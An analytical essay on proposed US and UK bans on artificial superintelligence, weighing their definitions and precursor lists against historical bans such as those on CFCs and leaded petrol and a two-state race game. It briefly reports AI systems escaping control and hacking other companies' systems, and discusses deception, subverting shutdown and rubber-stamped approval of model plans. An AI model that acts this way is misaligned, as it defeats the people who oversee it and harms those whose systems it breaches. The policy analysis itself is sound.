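The widest part of the bill covers systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, and nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them, whether they sold it or only used it internally. The first is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another is circumventing restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) names three more: a system's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans,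 and to modify its own functions. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from before the bill's introduction, Sanders's office said the ban would also cover dangerous abilities such as subverting shutdown commands.

Taken alone, the "could lead to" test would cover almost any improvement in AI, since even better memory or a faster chip could lead to superintelligence. The list of traits narrows the test somewhat, but some traits are easy to meet, since even a chatbot that bluffs at poker is deceiving a human. The word "possess" also extends the ban well beyond the big companies, because anyone who has downloaded a capable open-weight model might have a forbidden system at home.

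### Whether the American bill outlaws existing systems

Del Schlangen, writing in the libertarian magazine Reason in November 2026, argues that the bill would ban AI that companies already use. Schlangen cites the sponsors' press release, in which they say that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get round restrictions to hack into computers. Both abilities are on the bill's list of precursors, and either is enough to make a system illegal. The bill covers systems that simply "automate" research, as well as those that "greatly" accelerate it, which people could dispute that current models do. Schlangen adds that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones, which makes the bill's unclear limits riskier for anyone whose work might be covered.

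Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and spoke hopefully about medical breakthroughs. The bill would spare weaker systems, but that doesn't answer Schlangen's point about the leading ones. A better reply is that the sponsors want to stop the leading companies now. Their announcement cites cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta acknowledged that their AI had escaped control and hacked into other companies' systems. If those systems are already dangerous, it would make little sense for the bill to leave them alone.

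The sponsors' summary also suggests that some existing models could be kept, because the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. Removal might work for a narrow skill such as designing pathogens, but it would probably be much harder for AI research, since a model that is good at programming, mathematics and planning is likely to be good at AI research too.

Schlangen's more general complaint, that the bill bans systems for what they could do and not for harm they have done, is less convincing. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids a stockpile of nerve agent that has never hurt anyone, and few people think the ban should apply only after someone is hurt. But the point about the bill's text seems right. If the sponsors' description of current models is accurate, the bill covers them. It then loses the usual advantage of a pre-emptive ban, because companies would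 have to give up systems they already use. A drafter could fix this by specifying how much research a system must be able to do, and with how little human help, before the ban applies to it.

### The British bill

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September 2026. It is unlikely to pass because the government has said it won't support it (Figueiredo 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). The campaign group ControlAI drafted the bill with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The introduced bill's definition, which the law firm Pinsent Masons quotes in *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, is almost identical to the one in ControlAI's draft, *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. The draft also sets out the rules on precursors, though some details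 may have changed before Sobel introduced the bill.

The definition depends on an outcome and does not mention intelligence or human ability. It covers any AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. A system that surpassed every mathematician would therefore be legal if it posed no threat to the state, and a fairly narrow system that could shut down police communications might be illegal.

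ControlAI's draft surrounds this definition with three kinds of precursor, which ministers would specify in regulations:

- Resources are essential inputs that officials can count. Ministers must include compute, meaning the capacity of chips designed or set up mainly for AI. The draft requires monitoring of who receives it, but sets no limit.
- Skills are abilities that suggest a system is getting close to superintelligence. Ministers must include four: breaking into computer systems, manipulating people into seriously harmful actions, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons.
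- Accelerants are research goals that would make superintelligence much more likely or feasible. Ministers must include automated AI research, which ranges from proposing hypotheses to designing specialised chips.

Under the draft's rules on skills, developers would have to screen their training data and avoid rewarding the listed skills. Training designed to materially improve one of those skills could itself count as the crime of developing superintelligence. But the draft doesn't forbid owning a model that already has such a skill, so a British company could keep running a model that was good at hacking as long as it didn't train a better one. Schlangen's objection to the American bill therefore has much less force here, although a company that used an existing model for automated AI research would still commit an offence.

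Banning improvement is difficult because skills overlap. A model that gets better at writing software will probably also get better at finding flaws in other people's software. The draft therefore requires ministers to regulate abilities that carry over into the listed skills. An improvement counts as "material" if a qualified expert would call it meaningful, given the evidence available at the time. Depending on how ministers wrote the regulations, ordinary progress in programming could become hard to pursue legally, even though nobody would call the resulting model a superintelligence.

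The draft also sets two different standards for how much human involvement makes an activity legal. For skills, a system still acts "independently" if the human role is "nominal or perfunctory", so having a person click a button makes no difference. For automated research, a system has "material autonomy" only if nobody specified or approved its plans before each material stage. The draft doesn't require the person to review the plan carefully or understand it, so a company could employ staff to approve whatever its models propose without time to read it. Of all the gaps in the draft, this one looks most like the gap in the 1899 Hague ban on gas projectiles, which didn't mention gas released from cylinders.

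Under the draft, a developer could not defend itself by showing that its work aimed at benefits of any kind or that it was following a voluntary safety code. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, does make purpose a test. Purpose is a poor test for AI because the draft is meant to prevent accidents as well as malicious use.

### The objection to outcome definitions

Some lawyers with experience in technology companies think a rule against outcomes would be easy to evade. A company's lawyers have the job of finding out what it can still do under a ban. If the law forbids only systems that could defeat the government, they will say that the company's systems couldn't, and the regulator will have no test to prove them wrong. Rules against the spread of nuclear weapons are harder to evade because inspectors can weigh uranium and count centrifuges. Fairness is also a concern, because people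 facing prison should be able to know beforehand what the crime is.

Small choices of wording can make this worse. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes a separate proposal that defines superintelligence as systems that can compromise national security on their own, escape human oversight "and upend international stability". Read literally, the definition covers only systems capable of all three, so a defence lawyer would need to cast doubt on just one.

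Supporters of outcome definitions can answer that nobody yet knows how to build a superintelligence, so an exact technical description would probably describe the wrong thing. In 1939, physicists could warn that splitting uranium might lead to a bomb, but they could not have written sensible limits on centrifuges. If the limits are precise, companies also know exactly how close they can go. A vaguer rule might keep a cautious company further away, at least if its managers believe the government will enforce it. Some people who want a ban think careful drafting matters less than political will, because states have enforced nuclear rules with sanctions and air strikes as well as legal argument.

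The objection is strong against an outcome definition that stands alone. The British draft partly answers it, because prosecutors could rely on the offences about skills and automated research without proving that anyone had built a superintelligence. Under the draft, a material improvement in a listed skill also creates a presumption of substantial risk, though prosecutors would still have to show that the developer ignored that risk. But prosecutions would then rest mainly on these precursor rules, and the definition of superintelligence would serve mainly to explain their purpose. The law's clarity would depend on regulations that no minister has written.

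### Applying the four lines to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows how much the four approaches can differ on the same model. By September 2026, the month the model was released, OpenAI was reporting that its systems routinely completed research and development tasks that would take its staff days, according to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*.

Astra is probably legal under a definition based on outcome, because nobody has shown that it could overpower a government. A prosecutor would have to argue from smaller incidents and expert opinion, since there is no safe way to demonstrate that it could.

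If a ban defines forbidden systems by ability, whether it covers Astra depends on the wording. If it bans systems that match people across a broad range of tasks, Brockman's remark about AGI could be used as evidence against OpenAI. If it bans only systems that exceed people in most tasks, OpenAI's lawyers could point to everything Astra does worse than a trained professional, and the court would have to decide which tasks count and how good the professional has to be.

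Compute is the quickest test to apply. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, so Astra is almost certainly above the American bill's threshold. But that threshold puts Astra in the same category as the much weaker GPT-4. A regulator could use it to decide which developers to examine, but would learn very little from it about which of their models is dangerous.

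The rules about AI research are the most likely to apply to Astra. The American bill's test is whether a system can automate AI research, so OpenAI's own reports could be enough to show that Astra is forbidden. The British draft instead regulates what the company does. The work is legal if OpenAI's researchers choose the goals and approve each stage beforehand, even if Astra then runs the experiments, but it is a crime if Astra sets the direction and nobody approves it first. A regulator could find out which was happening only from the company's records or its staff.

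Such records might contain figures like those from Anthropic. GovAI cites Anthropic's report that AI systems completed 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. Under a 10% limit, the company would have been well within the law in March and far outside it by August. The figure also depends on what the company counts as a piece of work and as "high-level" supervision, and a legal penalty tied to the figure would give the company a strong reason to count differently.

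### A short bill against self-improvement

Casar has since suggested a narrower law. In November, the research organisation METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. The next day, Casar posted "Ban RSI", short for recursive self-improvement. In a podcast interview released on 11 November, he proposed a "skinny bill" for the next Congress, which he thought even some Republicans might support. The bill's message, as Reason reports it, would be that "we cannot just allow RSI to go unabated" until there is better control of the situation. By that description, the bill would be a moratorium, and it might permit some self-improvement within limits.

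Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, has planned something similar as part of a larger bill, the Human Control Over AI Act. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) describes the bill as banning models that recursively improve themselves or change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls. The ban would last until federal safeguards existed and a new agency approved the activity.

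A rule like this avoids the argument about what counts as superintelligence. It would restrict the process that could turn a manageable system into an unmanageable one within months, and leave companies free to sell the models they already have. People who think fears about superintelligence are exaggerated might still accept it, because they would lose little if they were right.

A ban on self-improvement needs to define the term. In the podcast interview, Casar cited the September bill to explain how the ban would work, but Schlangen notes that the bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it. A narrow definition might cover only a closed loop, in which an AI system designs, trains and launches its successor without human help. A company could avoid such a ban by keeping one person involved or by having a second company do the training. A broad definition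 might cover any use of AI that speeds up AI research, which would make it a crime for engineers to use ordinary coding assistants in that work.

A third approach, suggested by METR's estimate, is to regulate the effect by requiring a company to stop when AI makes its research go more than, say, twice as fast. This would catch a company whose staff approve everything without reading it. But an evaluator would have to work out how fast the research would have gone without AI, and would know only after the faster research had produced new models. The British draft's test of advance human approval can apply sooner. But it would do little unless it required the person giving approval to understand the plan and have time to refuse it, which would remove some of the speed that makes automated research attractive.

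## What users lose and what can replace it

What people lose under a ban depends largely on what it prohibits. Customers could keep today's AI models under a rule against recursive self-improvement, but would lose many of them under a rule against owning any model above a compute threshold.

When a technology is banned, its users lose the difference between its value and that of the best substitute, meaning another way to get most of what the technology provides. Suppose a solvent saves a factory $100,000 a year compared with cleaning parts by hand, and a safer solvent saves it $90,000. Banning the first solvent costs the factory $10,000 a year, plus the one-off expense of changing its equipment. Without the safer solvent, the ban would cost the full $100,000 a year. Users can therefore lose little from a ban on a very useful technology, as armies did when blinding lasers were banned, because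 they could still dazzle people.

Who bears the losses from a ban matters as much as their total. A loss of $1 billion spread over 100 million households is $10 each, and few people will campaign over $10. If the same loss is split evenly among four companies, each loses $250 million and has a strong reason to fight the ban. A company may support a ban, though, if it expects to sell the substitute.

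### Replacing the chemicals that destroyed ozone

Chemists working for General Motors identified chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as refrigerants in 1928. CFCs don't burn and are barely toxic. Manufacturers soon used them to propel sprays, clean electronics and blow bubbles into foam. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift into the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light.

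The American company DuPont then had nearly a quarter of the world's capacity to make CFCs, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), a study of the company's strategy. DuPont promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat, but it argued that restrictions would be premature and expensive. A spokesman said that industries connected with CFCs contributed $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed 200,000 people. Those figures covered the whole business, so they would measure the loss from a ban only if nobody could make a fridge or a deodorant any other way.

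Spray cans were the easiest CFC product to change. In 1975 Johnson Wax announced it would stop using CFCs in them, and competitors followed with hydrocarbon propellants, pumps and roll-on sticks. Almost every American company had switched by the time the United States banned non-essential aerosol uses in 1978, as Andersen, Sherman and colleagues (2018) recount in *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*. The lost sales left American CFC makers with too much factory capacity, and for more than a decade they couldn't raise prices faster than inflation.

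Replacing the chemicals in fridges and air conditioners was harder. DuPont identified HFC-134a as a possible replacement in 1976 and patented a way of making it in 1980, according to the environmental news site Dialogue Earth. But forecasts of ozone loss soon fell after new scientific reports, the Reagan administration had little interest in more regulation, and DuPont stopped funding research on alternatives. Richard Heckert, later the company's chairman, wrote that the substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive".

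In 1985, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The next summer, two DuPont employees calculated that growing CFC production would cause significant ozone loss, and the company began to expect strict American rules. In September 1986, DuPont announced its support for international limits.

DuPont said it was following the science. Maxwell and Briscoe think its commercial interests mattered too. The two main CFCs were barely profitable by then. DuPont expected to sell the substitutes at five to ten times the price, with few competitors able to make them. Customers would pay that much only if governments restricted the cheaper product. An international limit would also bind DuPont's European rivals, which had gained when the United States restricted CFCs in spray cans on its own.

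DuPont changed its position in stages. According to *Du Pont*, a critical history from Greenpeace, the company wanted 20 to 30 years for the transition, and in 1987 it told Congress that there was "no immediate crisis" requiring the United States to act alone. That September, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which at first required them only to freeze CFC production and then halve it by 1998. In March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere. Within a week DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs, and in 1990 governments agreed to end production by 2000.

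Some customers then moved faster than DuPont had planned. The company had hoped to sell electronics companies a new solvent, but they switched to water-based cleaning or to soldering methods that needed no cleaning. This undercut the most profitable part of DuPont's remaining CFC business. Fire safety specialists found that 90% of emissions of halons, a related group of chemicals used in extinguishers, came from tests and training, so most of those emissions could stop without a substitute.

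Andersen and colleagues report that by 2017 only 15% of the former uses had moved to related chemicals. The other 85% had switched to a different kind of technology, contained the chemicals better or ended. A search only for chemicals that behaved like CFCs would therefore have missed most of the substitutes. Several of these authors helped to run the treaty's institutions and may be generous to it.

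### What the switch cost

Early forecasts of what regulations would cost have been wrong in both directions. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999), in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, compared forecasts for 25 regulations with later results and found that 12 were too high and 6 too low. For CFCs, a 1986 forecast by the research organisation RAND was too high. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) offered two scenarios in 1988. One was about right, and the other was too low, partly because governments later sped up the phase-out, which left less time for cheaper methods to appear.

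Opponents of the phase-out expected it to cost much more. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The High Cost Of Cool* put the cost for American refrigeration and air conditioning at $44.5 billion to $99.4 billion over a decade. Per year, that is two to five times the roughly $2 billion that the National Academies' *Policy Implications of Greenhouse Warming* (1992) estimated for the entire American phase-out. Yet even the institute's highest figure comes to about $40 a year for each American.

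The refrigerant was a tiny part of the price of a fridge. CFCs sold for at most $1.75 a kilogram in 1987, so a fridge that held a fifth of a kilogram contained about 35 cents' worth. At ten times the price, the refrigerant would cost $3.50. Owners of existing equipment had more to lose, because a new chemical might not work in an old machine. A gradual phase-out let many of them put off switching until the old machine wore out.

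Environment Canada's *Le bon choix au bon moment* (1997) summarises a study for the Canadian government that estimated the worldwide cost at $235 billion between 1987 and 2060. The cost varied greatly by use.

| Use | Main replacement | Estimated cost to 2060 |
|---|---|---|
| Fridges and air conditioners | HFCs, with less harmful chlorine compounds as a stopgap | $95 billion |
| CFC solvents, mainly for electronics | Water-based cleaning, or soldering that needs no cleaning | $19 billion |
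| Spray cans | Hydrocarbon propellants, pumps and roll-ons | A saving of $5.3 billion |

The same study valued the avoided damage to fishing, farming and building materials at $459 billion, and estimated that there would be about 333,500 fewer deaths from skin cancer. Most of these sums were forecasts in 1997, and the fishing estimate relied on preliminary data. Lieberman argues in *Doomsday Déjà vu* that the harm from ozone loss was greatly exaggerated and the costs were unnecessarily high. The benefits are less certain than the cost of new refrigerants, but total costs would have to be about twice the Canadian estimate to cancel out the benefits, even without counting any lives saved.

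Small chemical producers, especially in developing countries, lost the most because they couldn't make the new products. The substitute HFCs are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to cut those as well.

### Whether the substitutes came first

Existing substitutes, often credited for the Montreal Protocol's success, explain it better for spray cans than for refrigerants. For spray cans, replacements were already on sale and cost less. DuPont had known about the refrigerant HFC-134a for a decade when governments signed the treaty, but nobody was producing it commercially. Carmakers jointly promised to use it before any factory was making it in quantity, and that promise gave chemical companies the confidence to invest.

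A possible substitute was known before the ban, and the ban led companies to produce it on a large scale. Restrictions made CFCs scarce and expensive, which solved the problem Heckert had described. From 1990 the United States also taxed CFCs at $1.37 a pound, about twice their price at the time, according to the New Rules Project's *US domestic phaseout of CFC's*. A government that waits for a substitute to become cheap may wait indefinitely, because companies have little reason to develop it while the original is legal.

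### Leaded petrol

Removing lead from petrol took far longer, even though substitutes were known from the start. In 1921, researchers at General Motors found that tetraethyl lead prevented engine knock, which happens when fuel ignites too early. A penny's worth treated a gallon. Scientists warned that it was poisonous, and in 1924 workers making it at a New Jersey refinery became violently delusional and several died. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned its sale. At a government conference in 1925, its makers argued that nothing else would work.

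General Motors and Standard Oil knew of several alternatives to leaded petrol. Kovarik (2005), in *Ethyl*, shows from company papers that General Motors had studied ethanol since 1916, and that a Standard Oil executive privately rated petrol blended with benzene as equal or superior to leaded petrol. The energy historian Vaclav Smil, in Engadget's *Hitting the Books*, points out that ethanol cost more than petrol and was in short supply. Ethanol could still have been used despite its higher price. In 1926 a government committee found no good grounds for a ban but called for more research. Independent research then stalled for about 40 years while the lead industry paid for its own.

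A 1970 US law required deep cuts in exhaust pollution from cars, and manufacturers met it with catalytic converters, which lead ruins. New American cars began using unleaded fuel in 1975, so demand for leaded fuel fell as old cars wore out. The EPA also tightened its limits on lead in fuel, especially after evidence grew that lead damaged children's brains, and the United States banned leaded fuel for road vehicles in 1996.

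Again, no single product took the place of lead. Newell and Rogers (2003), in *The Market-based Lead Phasedown*, find that a refinery process called isomerisation replaced about 40% of the knock resistance lost in the final stage, additives such as MTBE about a third, and other refinery processes most of the rest. The EPA expected this stage to cost refiners about $600 million a year, and Harrington and colleagues think that estimate was about right or too high. Small refineries, which often lacked the equipment for these processes, opposed the rules, as did the companies that made the lead additive. Some large refiners had already bought the equipment and came to favour strict limits, without exemptions for their smaller competitors.

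The change was even slower elsewhere. UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021) reports that 117 countries were still using leaded petrol in 2002, and that the last filling stations to sell it, in Algeria, stopped in July 2021. That was 96 years after the conference where the industry said it had no choice. A good substitute made the ban affordable, but that wasn't enough to bring it about while the people profiting from lead had more influence than the people exposed to it.

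### Has anyone banned a profitable technology with no substitute?

Some people who doubt that AI can be banned go further and claim that no government has ever banned a highly profitable technology that had no close substitute. The bans on CFCs and leaded petrol fit this claim. Human cloning, nuclear power and genetically modified crops look at first like possible exceptions.

Dozens of countries have outlawed cloning a baby since scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997. Nobody knows whether human cloning would have been highly profitable. Some owners pay tens of thousands of dollars to clone a pet, but Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, and that failure rate would be horrifying in people. Most couples who want a child have other options, including IVF and donated eggs or sperm. Scientists who wanted stem cells from cloned embryos got a substitute after the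 bans began, when Shinya Yamanaka showed in 2006 that ordinary cells could be reprogrammed to behave much like embryonic stem cells.

Nuclear power is a better test because the reactors were running and earning money. Germany decided in 2011 to close all of its reactors and shut the last three in 2023. Consumers had a near-perfect substitute, since electricity from coal plants works just as well, but pollution from those plants harmed people living downwind. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that the closures were costing about $12 billion a year, mostly through deaths from air pollution. Those deaths were scattered and hard to trace to the policy, while the power companies that lost their reactors negotiated about €2.4 billion in compensation. Italy gave up nuclear power after a referendum in 1987 and has since imported much of its electricity,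 including nuclear power from France.

The European Union has allowed farmers to grow almost no genetically modified crops, though it never banned them outright. The only one they grow commercially is a maize that resists the corn borer, a caterpillar, and most of it is grown in Spain, where the pest is a serious problem. Farmers elsewhere can plant ordinary seed and lose little. European livestock farmers would find it much harder to do without modified soya from the Americas, and the EU lets them import it.

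None of these is a clear exception to the claim, but that is partly because the claim is vague. Almost anything has a "near" substitute if the word is defined loosely enough, and a pre-emptive ban prevents anyone from finding out how profitable the technology would have been. Heroin may be the best counterexample, since it is very profitable, has no legal equivalent for people who want the high, and is illegal almost everywhere. But the illegal trade is enormous, which suggests that such a ban is much easier to pass than to enforce.

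### What could replace superintelligence

The usual proposal for AI is to ban general superintelligence but keep current and specialised systems, from chatbots to self-driving cars. Under the version Yudkowsky and Soares propose in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, most people would notice only that ChatGPT "wouldn't change quite so often". Businesses could still spend years working out how to use the models they have.

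Specialised systems can be very good substitutes for some purposes. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins from their chemical sequences, has helped biologists enormously without having general abilities. A drug company that needs only this kind of prediction would lose little under a ban on general superintelligence. But a company that wants an AI scientist to choose the disease, plan the experiments and interpret surprising results needs a system with much broader abilities, close to those a ban would forbid. The value of the exemption that Yudkowsky and Soares propose for medical AI therefore depends on how much medicine can achieve without those abilities.

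Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much of AI's expected value this compromise would preserve. It would probably keep most of what people get from AI today, along with gains from using it better. It would keep a much smaller share of what the biggest optimists expect, because they are counting on systems that can do nearly any job, including research that people can't do.

Investors have bet heavily on further progress. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned a combined capital spending of up to about $740 billion for the year, much of it on data centres. Spread over five years, a plausible working life for AI chips, the companies would have to earn back almost $150 billion a year before making any profit. Under a ban, the data centres could still run permitted models, but companies could be left with far more computing power than those models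 need, much as American CFC makers had too many factories after the spray can boycott.

A ban would also affect companies differently than in the CFC case. DuPont could expect to earn more from the substitutes than from the chemicals it gave up. The leading AI companies already sell the likely substitutes, and a ban would take away the more valuable products they hope to sell next. Some might save money if nobody had to pay for ever-larger training runs, and companies behind the frontier might welcome the chance to catch up. But once they did, they and their rivals would be selling similar models and competing on price. A coalition like the one between DuPont and environmental groups is possible, but only if some companies expected to gain more from the ban than they lost.

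### Medical and scientific gains

Critics of a ban, including the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, object that it would forgo medical and scientific gains. These losses are easy to overlook because the people who would have been cured don't know who they are. The losses could also be huge. Cancer kills about 10 million people a year. If superintelligence could halve that number and specialised AI couldn't, a ten-year delay would mean about 50 million more deaths.

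A ban could still prevent more deaths than it causes. Fifty million is about 0.6% of the world's population, so on this simple count a ten-year halt would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.6 percentage points. A permanent ban would have to lower it by more, because deaths from the lack of new cures would keep adding up. After a century they would come to 500 million, or about 6% of today's population.

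This calculation leaves out future generations, every other disease and every benefit besides longer life, but it shows that the disagreement is about the size of the risk. Someone who thinks a ban would remove a 10% risk of extinction should accept even the century of lost cures, while someone who puts the risk at 0.1% should reject even the ten-year halt. The benefit also depends on the ban working, because if law-abiding companies stopped while a secret project continued, the world could lose the cures and still face the danger.

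Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the benefits of superintelligence are imaginary if nobody can control it. A company can't sell cures, and a government can't use its military advantage, if the system kills everyone, so, they argue, a would-be owner loses nothing under a ban. The argument is sound if loss of control is certain. But a company that puts the chance at 10% sees a 90% chance of extraordinary profits. Its owners would die too if things went wrong, but its financial calculations don't include the other eight billion deaths.

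The reply also doesn't apply to systems that are better than today's but still controllable. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a ban on AI research would sacrifice these too, and say that society is "mostly not clamoring" for them, though people with untreatable illnesses might disagree. Inspection would partly determine how much of this work could continue, because a government that can't tell drug research from the development of more capable AI on the same chips may have to stop both.

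## Who has to agree, and why they would

A ban on advanced AI would need cooperation from people who might lose from it. Researchers could carry on quietly or move abroad. Companies and investors hoping to profit could lobby against it or relocate. Voters could punish politicians for passing a ban or for refusing to pass one. The few states able to build the technology matter most, because any one of them could defeat a ban by refusing to join.

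### Why signatures cannot replace capable states

In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which forbids its parties even to possess nuclear weapons. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined, and none has given up a warhead because of it. So far the treaty mostly binds states that had no nuclear weapons, though supporters hope it will make the weapons more shameful over time.

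The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 began with only three states, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. They agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, and because they had carried out nearly all the tests, most of the fallout stopped. France and China did not join, and France kept testing above ground until 1974 and China until 1980.

For advanced AI, the equivalent states are the United States and China, whose companies build the strongest models. A few others control essential supplies. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, points out that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Taiwan and the Netherlands could make a ban much easier to enforce, but the chips already in American and Chinese data centres would keep working without Taiwanese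 or Dutch consent.

### Researchers who stopped themselves

Biologists have several times agreed to pause research before any government made them. The best-known case is gene splicing. In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg put the experiment off. In July 1974 he and ten others published a letter asking scientists everywhere to defer experiments that gave bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and experiments that joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria.

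About 140 people, most of them scientists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They replaced the pause with rules that were stricter for experiments they judged more dangerous. Riskier work needed sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them, and a few experiments stayed off limits. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, made similar rules a condition of its grants.

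Nobody has found a scientist who broke the pause. But it lasted only about seven months, covered a few experiments that a small number of laboratories could do, and did little to the researchers beyond delaying their work. Discipline weakened once laboratories were competing. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, which was trying to clone the insulin gene before its rivals, used a piece of DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. The team said it later destroyed the results. Berg wrote in Nature in 2008 that a similar agreement had become harder to reach because many more scientists worked for companies.

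Human embryo editing has tested this kind of restraint for longer. In 2015 an international summit declared it irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until the method was safe and society broadly agreed to it. Three years later He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. Their father had the virus, but clinics could already prevent him from passing it on by washing the sperm, so the editing exposed the girls to a serious risk for very little benefit. Several American scientists had known about the plan, and none had made it public. Scientists around the world condemned He, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

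He Jiankui's punishment probably discouraged others, and for several years nobody announced another attempt. But in 2025, American start-ups including Preventive and Manhattan Genomics began raising money to develop embryo editing against inherited disease. The Wall Street Journal reported that Preventive had raised $30 million, that its backers included OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and that it had looked at working in countries with looser rules, such as the United Arab Emirates. The company says it won't start a pregnancy unless its research shows the method is safe. That year, three professional and industry bodies in gene and cell therapy asked for a ten-year international moratorium, but investors can fund the work without their approval.

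The most recent case is mirror bacteria, which nobody has built. All known life makes its proteins from left-handed building blocks and its DNA from right-handed ones, and a mirror bacterium would reverse both. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in Science that immune systems might not recognise such a bacterium, and that the viruses which normally keep bacteria in check couldn't infect it. It might then spread through people, animals and crops with little to stop it. The scientists asked researchers not to make one and funders not to pay for it. Some of them, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave it up.

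They gave up fairly little by holding back. They thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away, no company depended on one, and drug researchers can make useful mirror-image molecules by ordinary chemistry. Since then, biologists have argued about precursors. A mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins, could help make new drugs but would also be a large step towards a mirror cell, and biologists disagree about whether to stop before making one.

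Berg and the mirror-cell researchers could at least delay the work by stopping their own. The scientists who objected to embryo editing couldn't, because He Jiankui and the start-ups didn't need their help. An engineer at an AI company is in a similar position, because the company can replace anyone who refuses.

### A game with two states

States face a harder version of the problem because each has to worry about what its rival will do. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose two states could each build superintelligence. Winning the race is worth 10, and losing is worth 0. A catastrophe subtracts 100 from each state's payoff, whoever caused it. If both hold back, each gets 0. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. For simplicity, the chance of catastrophe, p, is the same whether one state races or both do.

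If the other state holds back, racing is worth 10 × (1 − p) − 100 × p on average, which is positive only if p is below 1 in 11, or about 9%. If the other state races, holding back doesn't remove the danger, so a state does better to race too and have a chance at the prize.

| What a state believes and does | If the other holds back | If the other races |
|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of catastrophe, holds back | 0 | −5 |
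| 5% chance of catastrophe, races | 4.5 | −0.25 |
| 20% chance of catastrophe, holds back | 0 | −20 |
| 20% chance of catastrophe, races | −12 | −16 |

At 5%, each state races whatever the other does, and both end up with −0.25, slightly worse than if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each state would gain by breaking a promise to hold back, so a treaty would need penalties for cheating.

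If both states put the danger at 20%, neither wants to cheat on an agreement that it expects the other to keep, but each will race if it expects the other to. They therefore need some trust, though they need less of it the more dangerous they think the technology is. At 10%, a state should hold back only if it is at least 82% sure that the other will. At 20% it needs to be only 25% sure, and at 50% about 5% sure. Two governments that deeply distrust each other could therefore still keep a ban if both thought the technology was dangerous enough.

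These figures depend on the invented payoffs. If losing the race is worth −10 instead of 0, the trust needed at a 20% risk rises from 25% to 40%. The value of winning matters even more. A government that values winning at 100, perhaps because it thinks the winner will dominate the world, would race alone at any risk below 50%.

Yudkowsky and Soares think that building superintelligence with anything like current methods would be suicide, and that leaders who understood this would hold back, want a treaty and help enforce it. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, they concede that a reckless state might accept a 5% chance of killing everyone for a 95% chance of wealth and power, but they argue that the real odds are far worse. They point out that even North Korea has never used its nuclear weapons.

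North Korea built nuclear weapons despite a treaty and years of sanctions. A nuclear weapon is fairly safe for its owner until somebody fires it, and a government might assume the same of superintelligence.

The bigger problem is that states disagree about the risk. Suppose one state puts it at 5% and the other at 20%. The first races whatever the other does. The second knows this, so it races too and gets −16 instead of the −20 it would get by holding back. One sceptical government is enough to start the race, even if the other would much prefer a ban. The two can't settle the disagreement by experiment, because the only conclusive test is to build the system. Each may also suspect the other of exaggerating the danger to slow its rival down, as France had reason to suspect when Britain proposed banning submarines.

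Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a coalition of powerful states could threaten a sceptical state, giving it a reason to comply even if it remained unconvinced. That could work against a small country, but it would be far more dangerous against the United States or China, and a ban needs both to agree.

### What AI researchers and companies say

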